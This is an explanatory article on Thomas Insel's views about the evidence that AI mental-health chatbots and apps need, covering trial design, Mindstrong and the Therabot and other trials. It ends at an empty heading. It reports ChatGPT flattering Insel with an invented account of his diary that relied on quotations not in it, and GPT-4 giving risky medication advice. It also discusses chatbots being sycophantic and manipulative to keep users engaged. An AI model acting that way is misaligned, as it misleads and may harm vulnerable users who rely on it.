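# Thomas Insel on the evidence AI mental-health tools need

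## Who Thomas Insel is and how mental-health tools are tested

Thomas Insel (born 1951) is an American psychiatrist and neuroscientist who directed the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), the US government's main funder of research on mental illness, from 2002 to 2015. Since 2023 he has written about the evidence people should have before they trust generative AI with mental health care. In *Chatbot Safety* (2026), Insel wrote that the evidence that chatbots work is "still thin" and that safety concerns are serious enough that developers have to earn users' trust. He sees the enormous popularity of chatbots as a sign of demand, not of benefit. But he told Axios' *Future of Health Care* (2026) that it would be a "tremendous mistake" to assume they can never be safe or effective.

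Insel separates general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which companies build for many uses, from purpose-built chatbots such as Ash and Therabot, which are only for psychological support. He expects more of the purpose-built kind but judges both by the same standard. In *I Shared 266 Pages of My Life with ChatGPT*, Insel (2025) granted that generative AI answers the familiar complaints about access, engagement and stigma, but argued that this does not make it therapy, because therapy has to change how a person thinks, feels and behaves. Researchers can measure whether a tool brings about such a change, though the difficulty varies.

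### Career and current ties

Insel tested treatments early in his research career. In the early 1980s he ran a double-blind trial of two antidepressants for obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which drug. According to his own biography page, *Meet Dr. Thomas “Tom” Insel*, this line of work found that a drug that acted on serotonin reduced obsessions and compulsions more than other antidepressants did. He then spent two decades in laboratory neuroscience before his thirteen years at NIMH.

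He left government for Google's life-sciences company, now called Verily, and led its mental health team until 2017. That year he co-founded Mindstrong Health, which made an early attempt to infer people's mental state from how they use their smartphones. Four more start-ups followed: Humanest Care, NeuraWell Therapeutics, Vanna Health and AdvocateMH. In 2019 he advised Governor Gavin Newsom of California on behavioural health, and in 2021 he co-founded MindSite News, which reprints many of his columns. His book *Healing: Our Path from Mental Illness to Mental Health* came out in February 2022.

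So Insel judges products in a market where he also has interests. Four current roles matter most:

- Slingshot AI, the maker of Ash. Pennic (2025), in *Slingshot AI Launches Ash*, listed Insel among the members of the company's expert and clinical advisory board in July 2025. Insel disclosed the tie in his October 2025 column. His February 2026 column, which compares Ash's safety with ChatGPT's, does not mention it in the version that MindSite News republished.
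- Benchmark Health, which he co-founded in 2025 and which, by his own description, develops AI tools for mental-health professionals.
- The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a nonprofit that assesses digital health products for insurers, employers and patients. PHTI named him to its first advisory board in December 2023, and PHTI still listed him there in mid-2025. Board members do not choose which products PHTI assesses, and they take no part in reviewing evidence or approving reports.
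- Vanna Health, a company for people with serious mental illness. Insel co-founded it in 2022, and both MindSite News and One Mind's *Thomas Insel* gave him as its executive chair in July 2026.

Biographical listings in the autumn of 2026 still included all four companies and institutions, though such listings can be out of date. They also listed him as a board member of Fountain House, a mental health charity. In March 2025, the University of Miami (2025) described him as a current member of the New York State Commission on the Future of Healthcare. He stepped down as chair of the Steinberg Institute, a Californian policy group, in 2024.

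### What users say and what they do

Clinical researchers can test a mental-health tool in steps that grow slower and more expensive. They can ask users whether they like it, track how long people keep using it, score symptoms before and after, run trials against a waiting list and then against another treatment, and follow people for years. These steps come from clinical research in general, not from Insel.

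The higher steps measure outcomes, meaning changes in a person's symptoms, functioning or survival. For depression the usual measure is the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire with a total score from 0 to 27, where higher is worse. PHTI's *Virtual Solutions for Depression and Anxiety* (2025), a review of 103 studies of digital products, treats a fall of five points as the smallest that matters to patients. A chatbot can also ask the nine questions during a conversation. However, Golden and Aboujaoude (2026) point out in *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* that researchers validated the questionnaire with fixed wording and order, so nobody yet knows whether the scores mean the same thing if a chatbot paraphrases the items.

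Satisfaction is the easiest thing to measure. Insel cites a RAND study in which 13.1% of young people had asked a chatbot for advice about their mental health, and 92.7% of those who had rated the advice as at least somewhat helpful. These figures show that young people will accept such advice, but not whether any of them became less depressed.

Insel's own experience illustrates the gap. In 2025 he gave ChatGPT a diary of about 150,000 words, which he had kept for twelve years, and asked for its themes. The answer flattered him so much that he took a full day to see it was nonsense, supported by quotations that were not in the diary. If he had filled out a satisfaction survey that first evening, he would have said he was delighted.

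Survey results also depend on who answers. Axios reported that 49% of Americans with ongoing mental health conditions had turned to large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, for psychological support in the past year. The figure appears to come from a survey that Golden and Aboujaoude describe more cautiously, as a non-random online sample of 499 adults who said they had a condition. People who answer online surveys may well be more willing than most people to try a chatbot.

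Engagement is how much and how often people use a tool. Retention is the share of people still using it after a given time, and attrition is the share lost. PHTI counts measures such as sessions completed, messages sent and days until a user drops out as user experience, separate from clinical results. An app that people delete after two days will not help them much, and PHTI reports that sustained use correlates strongly with better outcomes. But the causation could run the other way, since people who already feel better may find it easier to keep going.

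A further difficulty with chatbots is that people may come back because the chatbot agrees with them. Insel called ChatGPT "both engaging and manipulative". Both good care and dependence would likely produce high engagement.

Attrition also distorts the later steps. A company that averages the scores of everyone still using its app in week eight leaves out the people who quit in week two, some of them presumably because the app didn't help.

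### Symptom scores and the need for a comparison

A single-arm study follows users of a product with no comparison group. Researchers score symptoms at the start and again some weeks later, then report any fall. This does measure an outcome, and the developer learns something useful if symptoms haven't changed at all. But a fall in symptoms doesn't show that the product worked, because they might have fallen without it.

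People mostly look for help when they feel worst. Depression and anxiety fluctuate, so a score taken at the worst moment tends to be followed by a better one, whatever the person does in between. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and studies introduce it when they admit only people above a certain symptom score. Some episodes also end on their own, which PHTI calls spontaneous remission. Hope contributes to improvement too, as the clinical psychologist Adam Horwitz points out in PHTI's report, and so does the attention that comes with taking part in a study. People might also improve because of something else they did that month, such as starting medication or telling a friend about their distress.

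Suppose 100 people with an average PHQ-9 score of 16 use a chatbot for eight weeks, and their average falls to 11. Another 100 people, chosen at random from the same pool, spend those eight weeks waiting for access, and their average falls from 16 to 13.

| Invented group | Start | After 8 weeks | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot users | 16 | 11 | 5 |
| Waiting list | 16 | 13 | 3 |
| Difference | | | 2 |

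The researchers can credit only 2 points of the improvement to the chatbot. A single-arm study would have reported all 5, and the chatbot would have reached PHTI's five-point threshold even though most of the improvement had other causes.

Real figures are similar. PHTI, whose assessment excluded AI chatbots, averaged the results of seven studies that added digital lessons and exercises to usual care. PHQ-9 scores fell by 4.6 points with the added product and by 2.5 in the comparison groups, and PHTI puts the average difference at 2.2. The comparison groups therefore improved more than half as much without the product. In the study that PHTI lists as Rothman 2024, scores fell by 6.7 points with the product and 5.1 without it, so both groups crossed the five-point line.

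A larger improvement can be weaker evidence when fewer of the studies behind it had comparison groups. Among people not otherwise in psychotherapy, PHTI reports an average fall of 7.7 points for services that combine digital content with human therapists and 6.9 points for self-guided programs. For the self-guided programs, it can say that 3.9 of the 6.9 points were beyond the fall in the comparison groups. Most findings on particular combined services come from single-arm studies, which have no comparison group, and PHTI rates the certainty of that evidence as lower. It is therefore harder to tell how much of the 7.7-point fall is due to the services.

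### Trials against a waiting list and against a treatment

The invented study above is a randomized controlled trial, which assigns people by chance to a treatment or a comparison group so that researchers can credit later differences to the treatment. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use an app differ from people who do not, for example in motivation. The comparison group here is a waiting-list control, which gets the treatment only after the study ends.

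A waiting list controls for regression to the mean and for episodes that end by themselves, since these affect both groups equally. It does not control for hope or attention, because only one group gets the treatment. Golden and Aboujaoude make this objection to the trial of Therabot, and add that participants knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms. Unlike Insel's drug trial of the 1980s, a trial with a waiting list cannot hide from participants which group they are in.

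PHTI notes that people who sign up for help and are then told to wait can get worse from disappointment, or drop out at a different rate from the treated group. Either would skew the result. If disappointment reduced the waiting group's improvement by 1 point in the invented example, the chatbot's real effect would be 1 point instead of 2.

The remedy is to give the comparison group something as well, such as a sham app that takes the same time but lacks the supposedly active ingredient, or a treatment people already use. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* cites a randomized trial in which users of a depression chatbot improved more than people who received bibliotherapy (self-help reading). That is stronger evidence than doing better than a waiting list, because the readers also had something to do and some reason to expect it to work.

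Results are harder to interpret when a chatbot and the treatment it is compared with do equally well. Matching a therapist who uses proven methods is an excellent result, because the chatbot costs less. But if the chatbot matches a weak alternative, both may have had no effect, and researchers couldn't tell without an untreated group.

The choice of comparison can change the result a lot. In PHTI's review, digital content beat the comparison group by 3.9 points among people not receiving psychotherapy, but by only 2.2 points when researchers added it to usual care. Part of that gap is probably because the people not receiving psychotherapy started out more depressed, with an average score of 14.9 against 12.1, and people with higher scores have more room to improve.

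### Long-term outcomes and ordinary use

Most of the studies in PHTI's review followed people for 6 to 12 weeks. That is short for conditions that can return after successful treatment, and any benefit from a product's novelty may also wear off. Longer-term evidence is sparse and not very encouraging. PHTI tabulates eight comparisons for anxiety in people already receiving usual care. Seven ended within 12 weeks and favoured the digital product. The eighth ran for 24 weeks, and both groups improved by 2.0 points. One study cannot establish that the benefit fades, but PHTI asks for more comparative research on how long the effects last.

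Trials also provide little information about people who never volunteer for one. Horwitz warns that participants who join because they want the treatment may do better than ordinary users would. Real-world evidence has the advantage here because companies or researchers gather it from ordinary use of a product, outside a controlled trial. It can cover satisfaction, engagement or symptoms in very large numbers of people. But it usually lacks a comparison group, so the comparison in the invented example can't be made.

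Studying rare harms requires large numbers of users. Axios reported OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations in a given week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a trial with 200 ChatGPT users would be expected to include 0.3 such people in any week, compared with 1.2 million among 800 million weekly users. A company with access to those conversations can check how its chatbot responded. It is much harder to tell from the same records whether the chatbot left these people better or worse off than they would otherwise have been, which Insel calls the real question.

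## What Insel learned from mental-health apps and start-ups, 2015–2023

When Insel left government in 2015, he wanted better ways to measure mental illness. Psychiatrists have no laboratory test for depression, so they mostly ask patients how they are doing, and mental illness can distort the answer. Insel hoped smartphones could add an objective record. Researchers call this approach digital phenotyping. Software collects data from a phone or watch, and an algorithm infers the owner's mood, thinking or behaviour.

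### Mindstrong's smoke alarm

Insel joined Mindstrong as a co-founder in 2017, although MobiHealthNews' *Mental health platform Mindstrong to close HQ, lay off 128 employees* dates the company to 2014. Its app recorded how people typed, tapped and scrolled, but not what they wrote. Insel said in *Mindstrong Health Q&A* in 2018 that machine learning would find patterns in these movements that predicted mood and cognitive ability, as a substitute for the tests psychologists give in a clinic. He wanted to build a "digital smoke alarm" that would warn of a relapse early enough to prevent a crisis. He also described a study in which 5,000 trauma-centre patients would use the app, to help the company learn to predict which of them would develop post-traumatic stress disorder. About 20% of such patients do within a year.

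Mindstrong claimed much more for its app than its publications supported. When asked which disorders the app might detect, the founder, Paul Dagum, answered "all of them". Company officials said it could predict a patient's score on the Hamilton depression scale a week ahead, and Insel said it could detect a seven-point change. But Scientific American's *Can a Mood-Predicting Smartphone App Work?*, a STAT report from October 2018, found only a 27-person pilot study, two conference posters and a paper describing a planned trial. Mindstrong's website listed five completed trials, but the company had not published results from any of them. Insel said the company had accuracy figures but declined to give them, citing papers awaiting publication. By then, about 15 California counties were preparing to spend some $60 million over four years on Mindstrong and other apps.

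Nobody can judge an alarm without those figures. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients will relapse in a given month, and an alarm correctly classifies 90% of those who will relapse and 90% of those who won't. It goes off for 45 patients who will relapse and 95 who won't, so about two in three alarms are false. Any test for an uncommon event has this problem. Insel conceded that gloves, sticky fingers or a broken hand might also change how someone types, and that Mindstrong had not solved this. Rosalind Picard, who studies mood detection at MIT, doubted that typing alone would be enough.

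In *Can Mental Health Care Become More Human by Becoming More Digital?* (2023), Galatzer-Levy, Aranovich and Insel recalled that in 2019 they left the start-up where they had met. They don't name it, but Insel left Mindstrong that year. They had worried that they were building a smoke alarm when Anna, their composite patient with depression and an opioid addiction, "needed a fire extinguisher". Even an accurate alarm would not have shown that patients got better, and they were unsure what effect their technology had on anyone's treatment.

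Mindstrong later added remote therapy and became what the STAT reporter Ravindranath (2023) called "a run-of-the-mill counseling site". It had raised $160 million. In January 2023 it said it would stop treating patients in March, and it later laid off 128 workers. SonderMind, another mental health company, then bought the technology and took on some of the staff, as Olsen reported in *Mindstrong sells tech assets to SonderMind, shuts down operations*. Many of the ten former employees Ravindranath interviewed had felt intense pressure, including from investors, to sell a product they thought was not ready. Dagum told her that he had spent time on the road that he should have spent in the lab.

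In the STAT excerpt in Mad in America's *How Mindstrong’s Rush to Roll Out a ‘Smoke Alarm’ for Mental Illness*, Insel said the idea might have been right "but the execution was not". He may be right. A company with a sound method can still fail, so Mindstrong's collapse doesn't show whether typing patterns predict relapse. But when a company sells first and publishes later, outsiders can learn little from its failure.

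### The lessons of "Act 1"

Insel's *Digital mental health care* (2023) reviewed the industry in *npj Digital Medicine* the same month that Mindstrong announced it would end patient care. He did not mention Mindstrong. Venture capital firms had invested over $10 billion since 2017, and ten new companies had reached valuations above $1 billion. He contrasted this with "depressingly low" engagement with the products and little evidence of efficacy from randomized trials. He called the decade the first of five acts and drew five lessons from it.

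Insel learned that technology is only part of the answer. The most successful companies had mostly put existing services online, and most studies found that digital psychotherapy needed a human involved to keep people engaged. He also learned that companies treating patients can't behave like ordinary technology companies. He admired the industry's habit of studying users and collecting data, but not its "move fast and break things" attitude, and he thought too few clinicians had real authority in these start-ups.

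The third lesson concerned money. Advertising directly to patients was expensive, and a company that treats addiction properly will sometimes refuse patients what they want and get bad reviews for it. Employers who offered therapy apps as a benefit often found that few staff used them. Insurers mostly paid for each service delivered, so digital tools earned little for improving results. In April 2023, Pear Therapeutics, which sold apps on prescription, filed for bankruptcy and cut 92% of its workforce. Ravindranath reported that the company had been struggling to find a viable business model.

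Insel's fourth lesson was that little of the investment had gone to the most severely ill. Start-ups preferred to work on mild anxiety and depression, for which a mindfulness app has broad appeal, rather than on psychosis or several illnesses at once. His fifth lesson was that a lack of regulation hurts developers as well as patients and clinicians.

### Many trials, few remaining users

Insel's remark about trials needs qualifying. Six years earlier, in *Three Problems With Current Digital Mental Health Research* (2017), Mohr, Weingardt and Reddy had described a growing body of randomized trials in which web and mobile tools worked. But they found a lack of evidence that clinics could put such tools into practice. In 2024, Jake Linardon and colleagues pooled 176 randomized trials of mental-health apps in *World Psychiatry*. Compared with control groups, apps had a real but small average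 effect, reducing symptoms of depression by 0.28 standard deviations and symptoms of generalized anxiety by 0.26. If PHQ-9 scores in a group have a standard deviation of 5 points, 0.28 comes to 1.4 points.

That pooled average was published a year after Insel's article, but many of the trials behind it were already out, so "little evidence" was too strong for apps as a class. It is a fairer description of a particular product in an app store, because a trial of one app is weak evidence about another with different content. The Regulatory Review's *Does Industry Self-Regulation of Mental Health Apps Protect Consumers?* (2023) summarizes a similar argument by Fowler and Roberts, who accept that some apps reduce depressive symptoms but warn that others may do harm and that consumers can't tell them apart.

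Insel had stronger evidence for his views on engagement. In 2019 Amit Baumel and colleagues published usage data for 93 mental-health apps with at least 10,000 installs each. At the median app, 3.9% of users remained after 15 days and 3.3% after 30. People in trials have agreed to take part, and researchers remind them to fill in questionnaires, so a trial can find a benefit that most people who download the same app stop using it too soon to get.

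An app's reported success rate can depend heavily on the choice of denominator. Suppose 1,000 people install an app and 40 are still using it after a month, of whom 24 have improved. The company can truthfully advertise that 60% of its continuing users improved, even though those 24 people are only 2.4% of everyone who installed the app.

Neither percentage measures the app's effect. Some of the 960 who left may have improved too, perhaps because of the app, but nobody asked them. Some of the 24 would have improved anyway. A randomized trial deals with both problems if the researchers follow up everyone they assigned to the app, including those who stopped using it, and compare them with everyone in the other group. If the app costs almost nothing to supply and a million people install it, 2.4% is 24,000 people, and helping even a fraction of them might justify the expense. Judging whether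 it does requires knowing that fraction and whether the app harmed anyone who left.

### Acts 2 to 5 as tests

Insel said four more acts should follow. They can be read as a series of tests, since success in one does not guarantee success in the next.

| Act | What has to improve | What would show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Quality | Better clinical outcomes, with privacy problems resolved and links to primary care |
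| 3 | Equity and engagement | Good care for people whom the system has missed or who distrust it |
| 4 | Regulation and insurance | Routine coverage, with a process that ensures efficacy, effectiveness and safety |
| 5 | Population health | Less illness, fewer deaths and longer lives among people with mental illness |

Insel uses "engagement" in two senses. When he complains of low engagement with digital products, he means that people stop using them. In Act 3, he means that people with mental illness never enter care. An app could do well in the first sense by keeping a small number of committed users with mild anxiety, yet do nothing to bring people with mental illness into care.

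The order is also a little odd, because companies are to demonstrate better outcomes in Act 2, but the process for judging efficacy comes only in Act 4. Insel partly addresses this by saying that much of the work will advance simultaneously. Still, until someone sets the rules, each company can choose its own measure of success, and the attrition example shows how flattering that choice can be.

The test in Act 5 is the hardest to interpret. Insel pointed out that population outcomes had worsened over the previous decade even though more people were receiving treatment, and he expected any effect on the population to take at least another decade to appear. His point is a useful warning against measuring success by the number of patients treated. But death rates also depend on housing, drug supply and much else. In *Recovery*, a set of lecture slides, Insel (2021) attributed only 10% of health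 to health care and 70% to social factors and behaviour. If that is roughly right, a very good digital treatment might barely change life expectancy, and life expectancy could rise even while a useless one was in use.

### Regulation when the software keeps changing

Insel's fifth lesson contains his most important argument about evidence. He regretted that digital mental health had no process for defining efficacy and safety. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has clear guidelines for drugs, but no agency regulates psychotherapy, whether a therapist delivers it in person or online. Medicines also have a surveillance system for adverse events, while digital mental health had no clear way to track them. But he also wrote that constantly changing software does not fit the FDA's process, "nor does it lend itself to traditional randomized clinical trials".

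His premise about regulation was somewhat overstated. In Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Need Mental Health Help*, Thompson, a lawyer who advises companies on FDA rules, called the agency "really, really lax" in enforcing them. Wellness apps could avoid regulation, but industry experts thought that apps offering individual diagnoses or treatment recommendations clearly fell within the FDA's authority. For those apps, the problem was weak enforcement of existing rules. FDA authorization also didn't guarantee commercial success, since Pear had it for its apps and still went bankrupt.

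Suppose researchers begin a one-year trial of a digital tool in January, and the company changes its algorithm every month. By December they have results either for a version nobody still uses or for a mixture of twelve versions. Freezing the product for a year would solve this, but users might then leave for a competitor that kept improving. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues made the point more cautiously than Insel did alone, writing that frequent changes "might" make digital tools difficult to evaluate by traditional trials. They also warned that companies were spreading innovations without the intensive testing that people expect of a new drug.

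Their own essay includes a partial counterexample, a randomized trial, co-authored by Aranovich, of a depression treatment that used phone data to choose what to send each patient and adjusted to how the patient responded. Patients who received it improved more than those who had treatment as usual. So researchers can run a trial of software that adapts to its users, provided they test the method of adapting. A trial is harder when the company changes the method itself. For that case, Decera Clinical describes a proposal by researchers in Utah and Connecticut to alter the standard trial so that developers can keep updating an app during the trial.

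Frequent updates make one kind of randomization easier. A company can randomly assign half its users to the new version and half to the old one, then compare their symptoms a month later. This shows which version is better, but not whether either works.

For Act 4, Insel wanted a new public-private process, different from the one for drugs, "with an eye to real world evidence as well as more traditional clinical trials". He suggested that companies work with the FDA and the National Institutes of Health on guidelines for quality, privacy, trust and safety.

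These claims are compatible if trials and records from ordinary use serve different purposes. A trial could establish that a product works better than a fair comparison. Records could then show whether people keep using it, whether results get worse after an update, and whether rare harms appear. If results worsened or harms appeared, the developer would have to run another trial. This is a reasonable way to complete Insel's proposal, but he did not spell it out. He did not say how large a change should require a new trial, who would have to report adverse events, or what regulators should do when ordinary use and a trial give different results. Without such rules, a developer could cite the poor fit between software and trials as a reason never to run one. Insel's article does not support that conclusion, though his wording does not rule it out.

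### Ordinary care is barely measured either

Insel was at least as critical of conventional care. In Aventine's *Technology and Mental Health Care*, a podcast interview about his book *Healing*, he said that only about 19% of providers measure anything that looks like an outcome, and that this would be unacceptable elsewhere in medicine. The figure is probably old. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues say that under 20% of clinicians use validated rating scales to track progress, and they credit that number to a 2015 Kennedy Forum report.

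In an essay on digital start-ups, Insel grouped his complaints into problems of engagement, quality of care and accountability, and asked whether the companies' clinical value matches their economic value. He gave details in his 2021 slides: 60% of people with mental disorders receive no care, the care that others get is fragmented and driven by crises, and "we don't measure outcomes". He paired the last problem with measurement-based care, in which clinicians score symptoms regularly and use the scores to decide what to do next. In the podcast, he cited a British company that offers therapy only remotely and continually shows therapists and patients their results. He said its outcomes have consistently improved.

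Insel also wanted insurers to pay for results, which would give providers a reason to measure them. But an insurer that pays for every fall in symptoms will also pay for improvements that would have happened without treatment. Providers would have a reason to prefer patients who are likely to recover, which could worsen the neglect of severe illness that he complained about.

The state of ordinary care also affects how good a digital tool has to be. At the end of 2023, in Woebot Health's *Beyond the Status Quo*, a conversation with the founder of a chatbot company, Insel said that people who work in health care answer worries about AI by asking "compared to what?" He argued that perfection was not available and that the current quality of care was dire. This is a fair objection to rejecting a tool because it sometimes fails, since a person who would otherwise wait months for a mediocre therapist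 might be better off with an imperfect app.

Insel complained that four providers in five don't measure outcomes. If that is right, nobody knows how well most ordinary care works, and a company that claims to do better has to measure both its own results and those of ordinary care. Insel did not treat the poor state of care as an excuse for poor tools. In the same conversation he dismissed the industry's pride in widening access, saying "if it's access to crap, that's not progress". SmartBrief reported that he told a health insurers' forum that more people getting treatment online was not enough: "You need to see results."

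## Generative chatbots and the first evidence that they help, 2023–2025

In June 2023, five months after his review of the app industry, Insel turned to generative AI. Earlier mental-health chatbots mostly picked their replies from a script, whereas generative models compose new ones. In *Generative AI and mental health* (2023), an essay for Microsoft's *AI Anthology*, he described trying out GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, and chose four uses that might help soon:

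- Summarizing therapy sessions, with scores for the patient's behaviour, cognition and mood each time.
- Helping the people who answer 988, the US crisis line, judge how serious a call is and respond to it.
- Advising clinicians and volunteers, especially those with little psychiatric training.
- Delivering psychotherapy by chatbot.

He offered all four as "domains for research" and wrote that new interventions in health care require "demonstration of safety and efficacy", and sometimes regulatory approval. He didn't say what kind of study would count as a demonstration.

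Insel thought future versions of GPT-4 could deliver highly structured treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. But he repeated his earlier point that sustained engagement usually requires a human therapist.

Insel's own evidence was informal. He was most surprised by the use of chatbots to advise clinicians, and gave the example of a 27-year-old woman with bipolar disorder who worried about gaining weight on lithium before her wedding. GPT-4 summarized the research and listed other drugs. It then advised her to "keep her eyes on the prize", because marrying a supportive spouse could matter more than the risk of a manic episode off lithium. Insel admired the answer as a synthesis. But the advice is risky, and a worried patient might be glad to hear it. He offered no evidence that clinicians who received such answers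 would treat patients better.

### "Both engaging and manipulative"

Within two years, human therapists looked less necessary for keeping people engaged. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* argues that generative chatbots, unlike earlier digital tools, keep their users by responding to emotional cues and individual needs. In an October 2025 column about ChatGPT making things up, Insel wrote that about 10% of its 700 to 800 million weekly users turned to it for personal reflection, journaling or life advice, a figure he credited to ChatGPT itself.

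The column's main evidence is Insel's experiment with his diary. ChatGPT's 1,400-word answer, titled "The Evolving Self", described a journey "from mastery to mindfulness" with integration as its main theme. When he then asked it to analyse only 2014 and 2015, it reached essentially the same conclusion. This was his most informative test, because a story of twelve years' growth should not fit the first two years equally well. The answer also referred to 1,500 pages, although the diary had 266.

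AI developers call a model's tendency to flatter "sycophancy". Insel thought he had seen something worse, an algorithm working out what he wanted to hear. One diary can't establish that, because a stock story about ambition giving way to wisdom would please many elderly diarists even if the algorithm had inferred nothing about them. But his worry about engagement doesn't depend on whether it had, since a person who feels understood may come back either way.

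Although low use of the older apps was a bad sign, high use of a chatbot doesn't necessarily mean that it helps. Insel wrote that therapy involves "overcoming avoidance", and people may return to a chatbot because it helps them do this or because it makes avoidance more comfortable. Someone with obsessive fears might ask for reassurance forty times a day, which would count as high use but would probably make the fears worse.

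The researchers behind Therabot called companion chatbots highly engaging but "not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms", as quoted in Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025).

### The Therabot trial

The psychiatrist Michael Heinz and the clinical psychologist Nicholas Jacobson began building Therabot at Dartmouth in 2019. According to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), Therabot was the first generative mental-health chatbot to show clinical results in a published trial. *NEJM AI* published the trial in March 2025.

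The team recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had symptoms of major depression or generalized anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one of these. The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list, according to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. For four weeks, the Therabot group received daily prompts to use the chatbot, and for the next four they could use it if they liked. The researchers compared the groups' symptoms after four and eight weeks.

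| Symptoms | Measure | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depression | Fall in PHQ-9 score, Therabot against waiting list | 6.1 against 2.6 | 7.9 against 4.2 |
| Anxiety | Difference between groups, in standard deviations | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Weight concerns | Difference between groups, in standard deviations | 0.82 | 0.63 |

These are large effects. The difference in depression was 3.5 points at four weeks and 3.7 at eight, compared with perhaps 1.4 points for the average mental-health app. But the estimates are imprecise. For weight concerns at eight weeks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07, almost no effect, to 1.18.

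Dartmouth's publicity piece *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) gives average reductions of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns related to eating disorders. These figures measure the change in Therabot's users alone, not how much more they improved than the waiting group. By week eight, the waiting group's depression scores had fallen 53% as much as the Therabot group's, so about half of the users' improvement in depression would probably have happened without the chatbot.

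Participants sent Therabot 260 messages on average and used it on 24 days. In *World's first therapy chatbot proves AI can provide 'gold-standard' care* (The Brighter Side of News), Jacobson said participants used it for six hours on average, which he equated with eight therapy sessions. He said the results were comparable to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy". But the trial had no group that saw a therapist, so he was comparing his participants with patients in other studies.

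Staff read every reply after Therabot had sent it, and contacted the participant if a reply was inappropriate. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct Therabot, or about once per 1,000 messages from participants and once for every four people in the group. The trial tested Therabot under supervision by trained staff, so a company can't use it as evidence that an unsupervised chatbot is safe. Heinz made a similar point in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), where he stressed that much critical work remained before generative AI could treat people.

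Golden and Aboujaoude's objections to the waiting list and the self-rated symptoms remain the most serious. The researchers had planned equal contact with both groups where possible to reduce the problem, but an occasional message from a researcher is not much like a chatbot that answers at any hour. National Elf Service adds that around 27% of participants were already receiving other treatment. Randomization largely resolves this concern, since it should have split those people about evenly between the groups. Another complaint, which randomization doesn't resolve, is that participants were unusually well educated and had volunteered to try an AI chatbot. Heinz and colleagues conceded that their sample might lean towards younger people who were open to AI, and that longer studies were needed. Attrition can't plausibly explain the result, because only seven people dropped out or withdrew.

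Insel's October 2025 column, written seven months after the trial appeared, doesn't mention it.

### Harder comparisons

In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, published in January 2026, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues randomly assigned 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to one of two self-help programs for six weeks. One was Limbic Care, an app with a generative chatbot. The other was a digital workbook that taught the same CBT curriculum through text and pictures. The app group used their program 2.4 times as often and for 3.8 times as long as the workbook group, but their anxiety and depression did not improve any more.

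The trial assigned people to the chatbot at random, so differences in motivation can't explain this result. The chatbot greatly increased engagement, but on average the extra engagement had no detectable effect on symptoms. People who used the app's guided sessions had larger falls in anxiety, but they chose to use them, so self-selection could explain the difference. Limbic's own researchers took part in the study and had predicted that the app would do better, so bias in its favour is unlikely to explain the disappointing result. The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show whether either program worked.

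Insel expects more of purpose-built chatbots than of general-purpose ones. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, with 147 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment. For three weeks, one group used ChatMind, a therapy chatbot, another talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and a third only filled in questionnaires. Depression scores on the PHQ-9 improved more with either chatbot than with questionnaires alone, by 0.47 standard deviations for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. Neither chatbot produced a significant benefit on measures of anxiety or well-being, or on another depression scale. ChatMind did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure, and fewer of its users completed all nine sessions (39%, compared with 62% for ChatGPT).

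This doesn't refute Insel, because the researchers had planned their sample to detect only a very large effect and could easily have missed a modest advantage for ChatMind. In *GenAI-DBT*, a smaller pilot, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern of use. Their 45 students stuck to a purpose-built mindfulness tool in 71% of weeks, compared with 42% for a general-purpose chatbot. The authors wrote that their findings did not establish clinical efficacy.

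In the most favourable comparison, a trial in *JAMA Network Open*, university students in distress used a conversational AI platform, attended face-to-face group therapy or waited. After 12 weeks, those using the platform had lower anxiety scores than those in group therapy, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). But Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reports that the investigators said such a system was probably "best suited as an adjunct or early intervention tool".

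Pooled results from trials of generative AI are weaker than Therabot's. Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, summarizes a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials. The average benefit for depression was 0.21 standard deviations, but a stricter statistical method could not rule out zero. The average for anxiety was 0.14 and not statistically significant. The reviewers rated 14 of the 20 trials at high risk of bias and only two at low risk. Linardon's averages for mental-health apps were somewhat higher for both conditions. The two reviews covered trials with different comparison groups, so their averages can't be used to rank the technologies, but they give no sign that generative AI has made treatment much more effective.

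Therabot's effect on anxiety looks particularly unusual. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* pooled eight studies and found an average benefit of 0.03 for anxiety and 0.40 for depression. The Therabot trial found a benefit of 0.84 for anxiety at four weeks. Longer use does not guarantee a benefit. Yesil (2026), in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, reports that a year of access to a generative chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression in new and expectant mothers.

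### What happened to 305 Ash users

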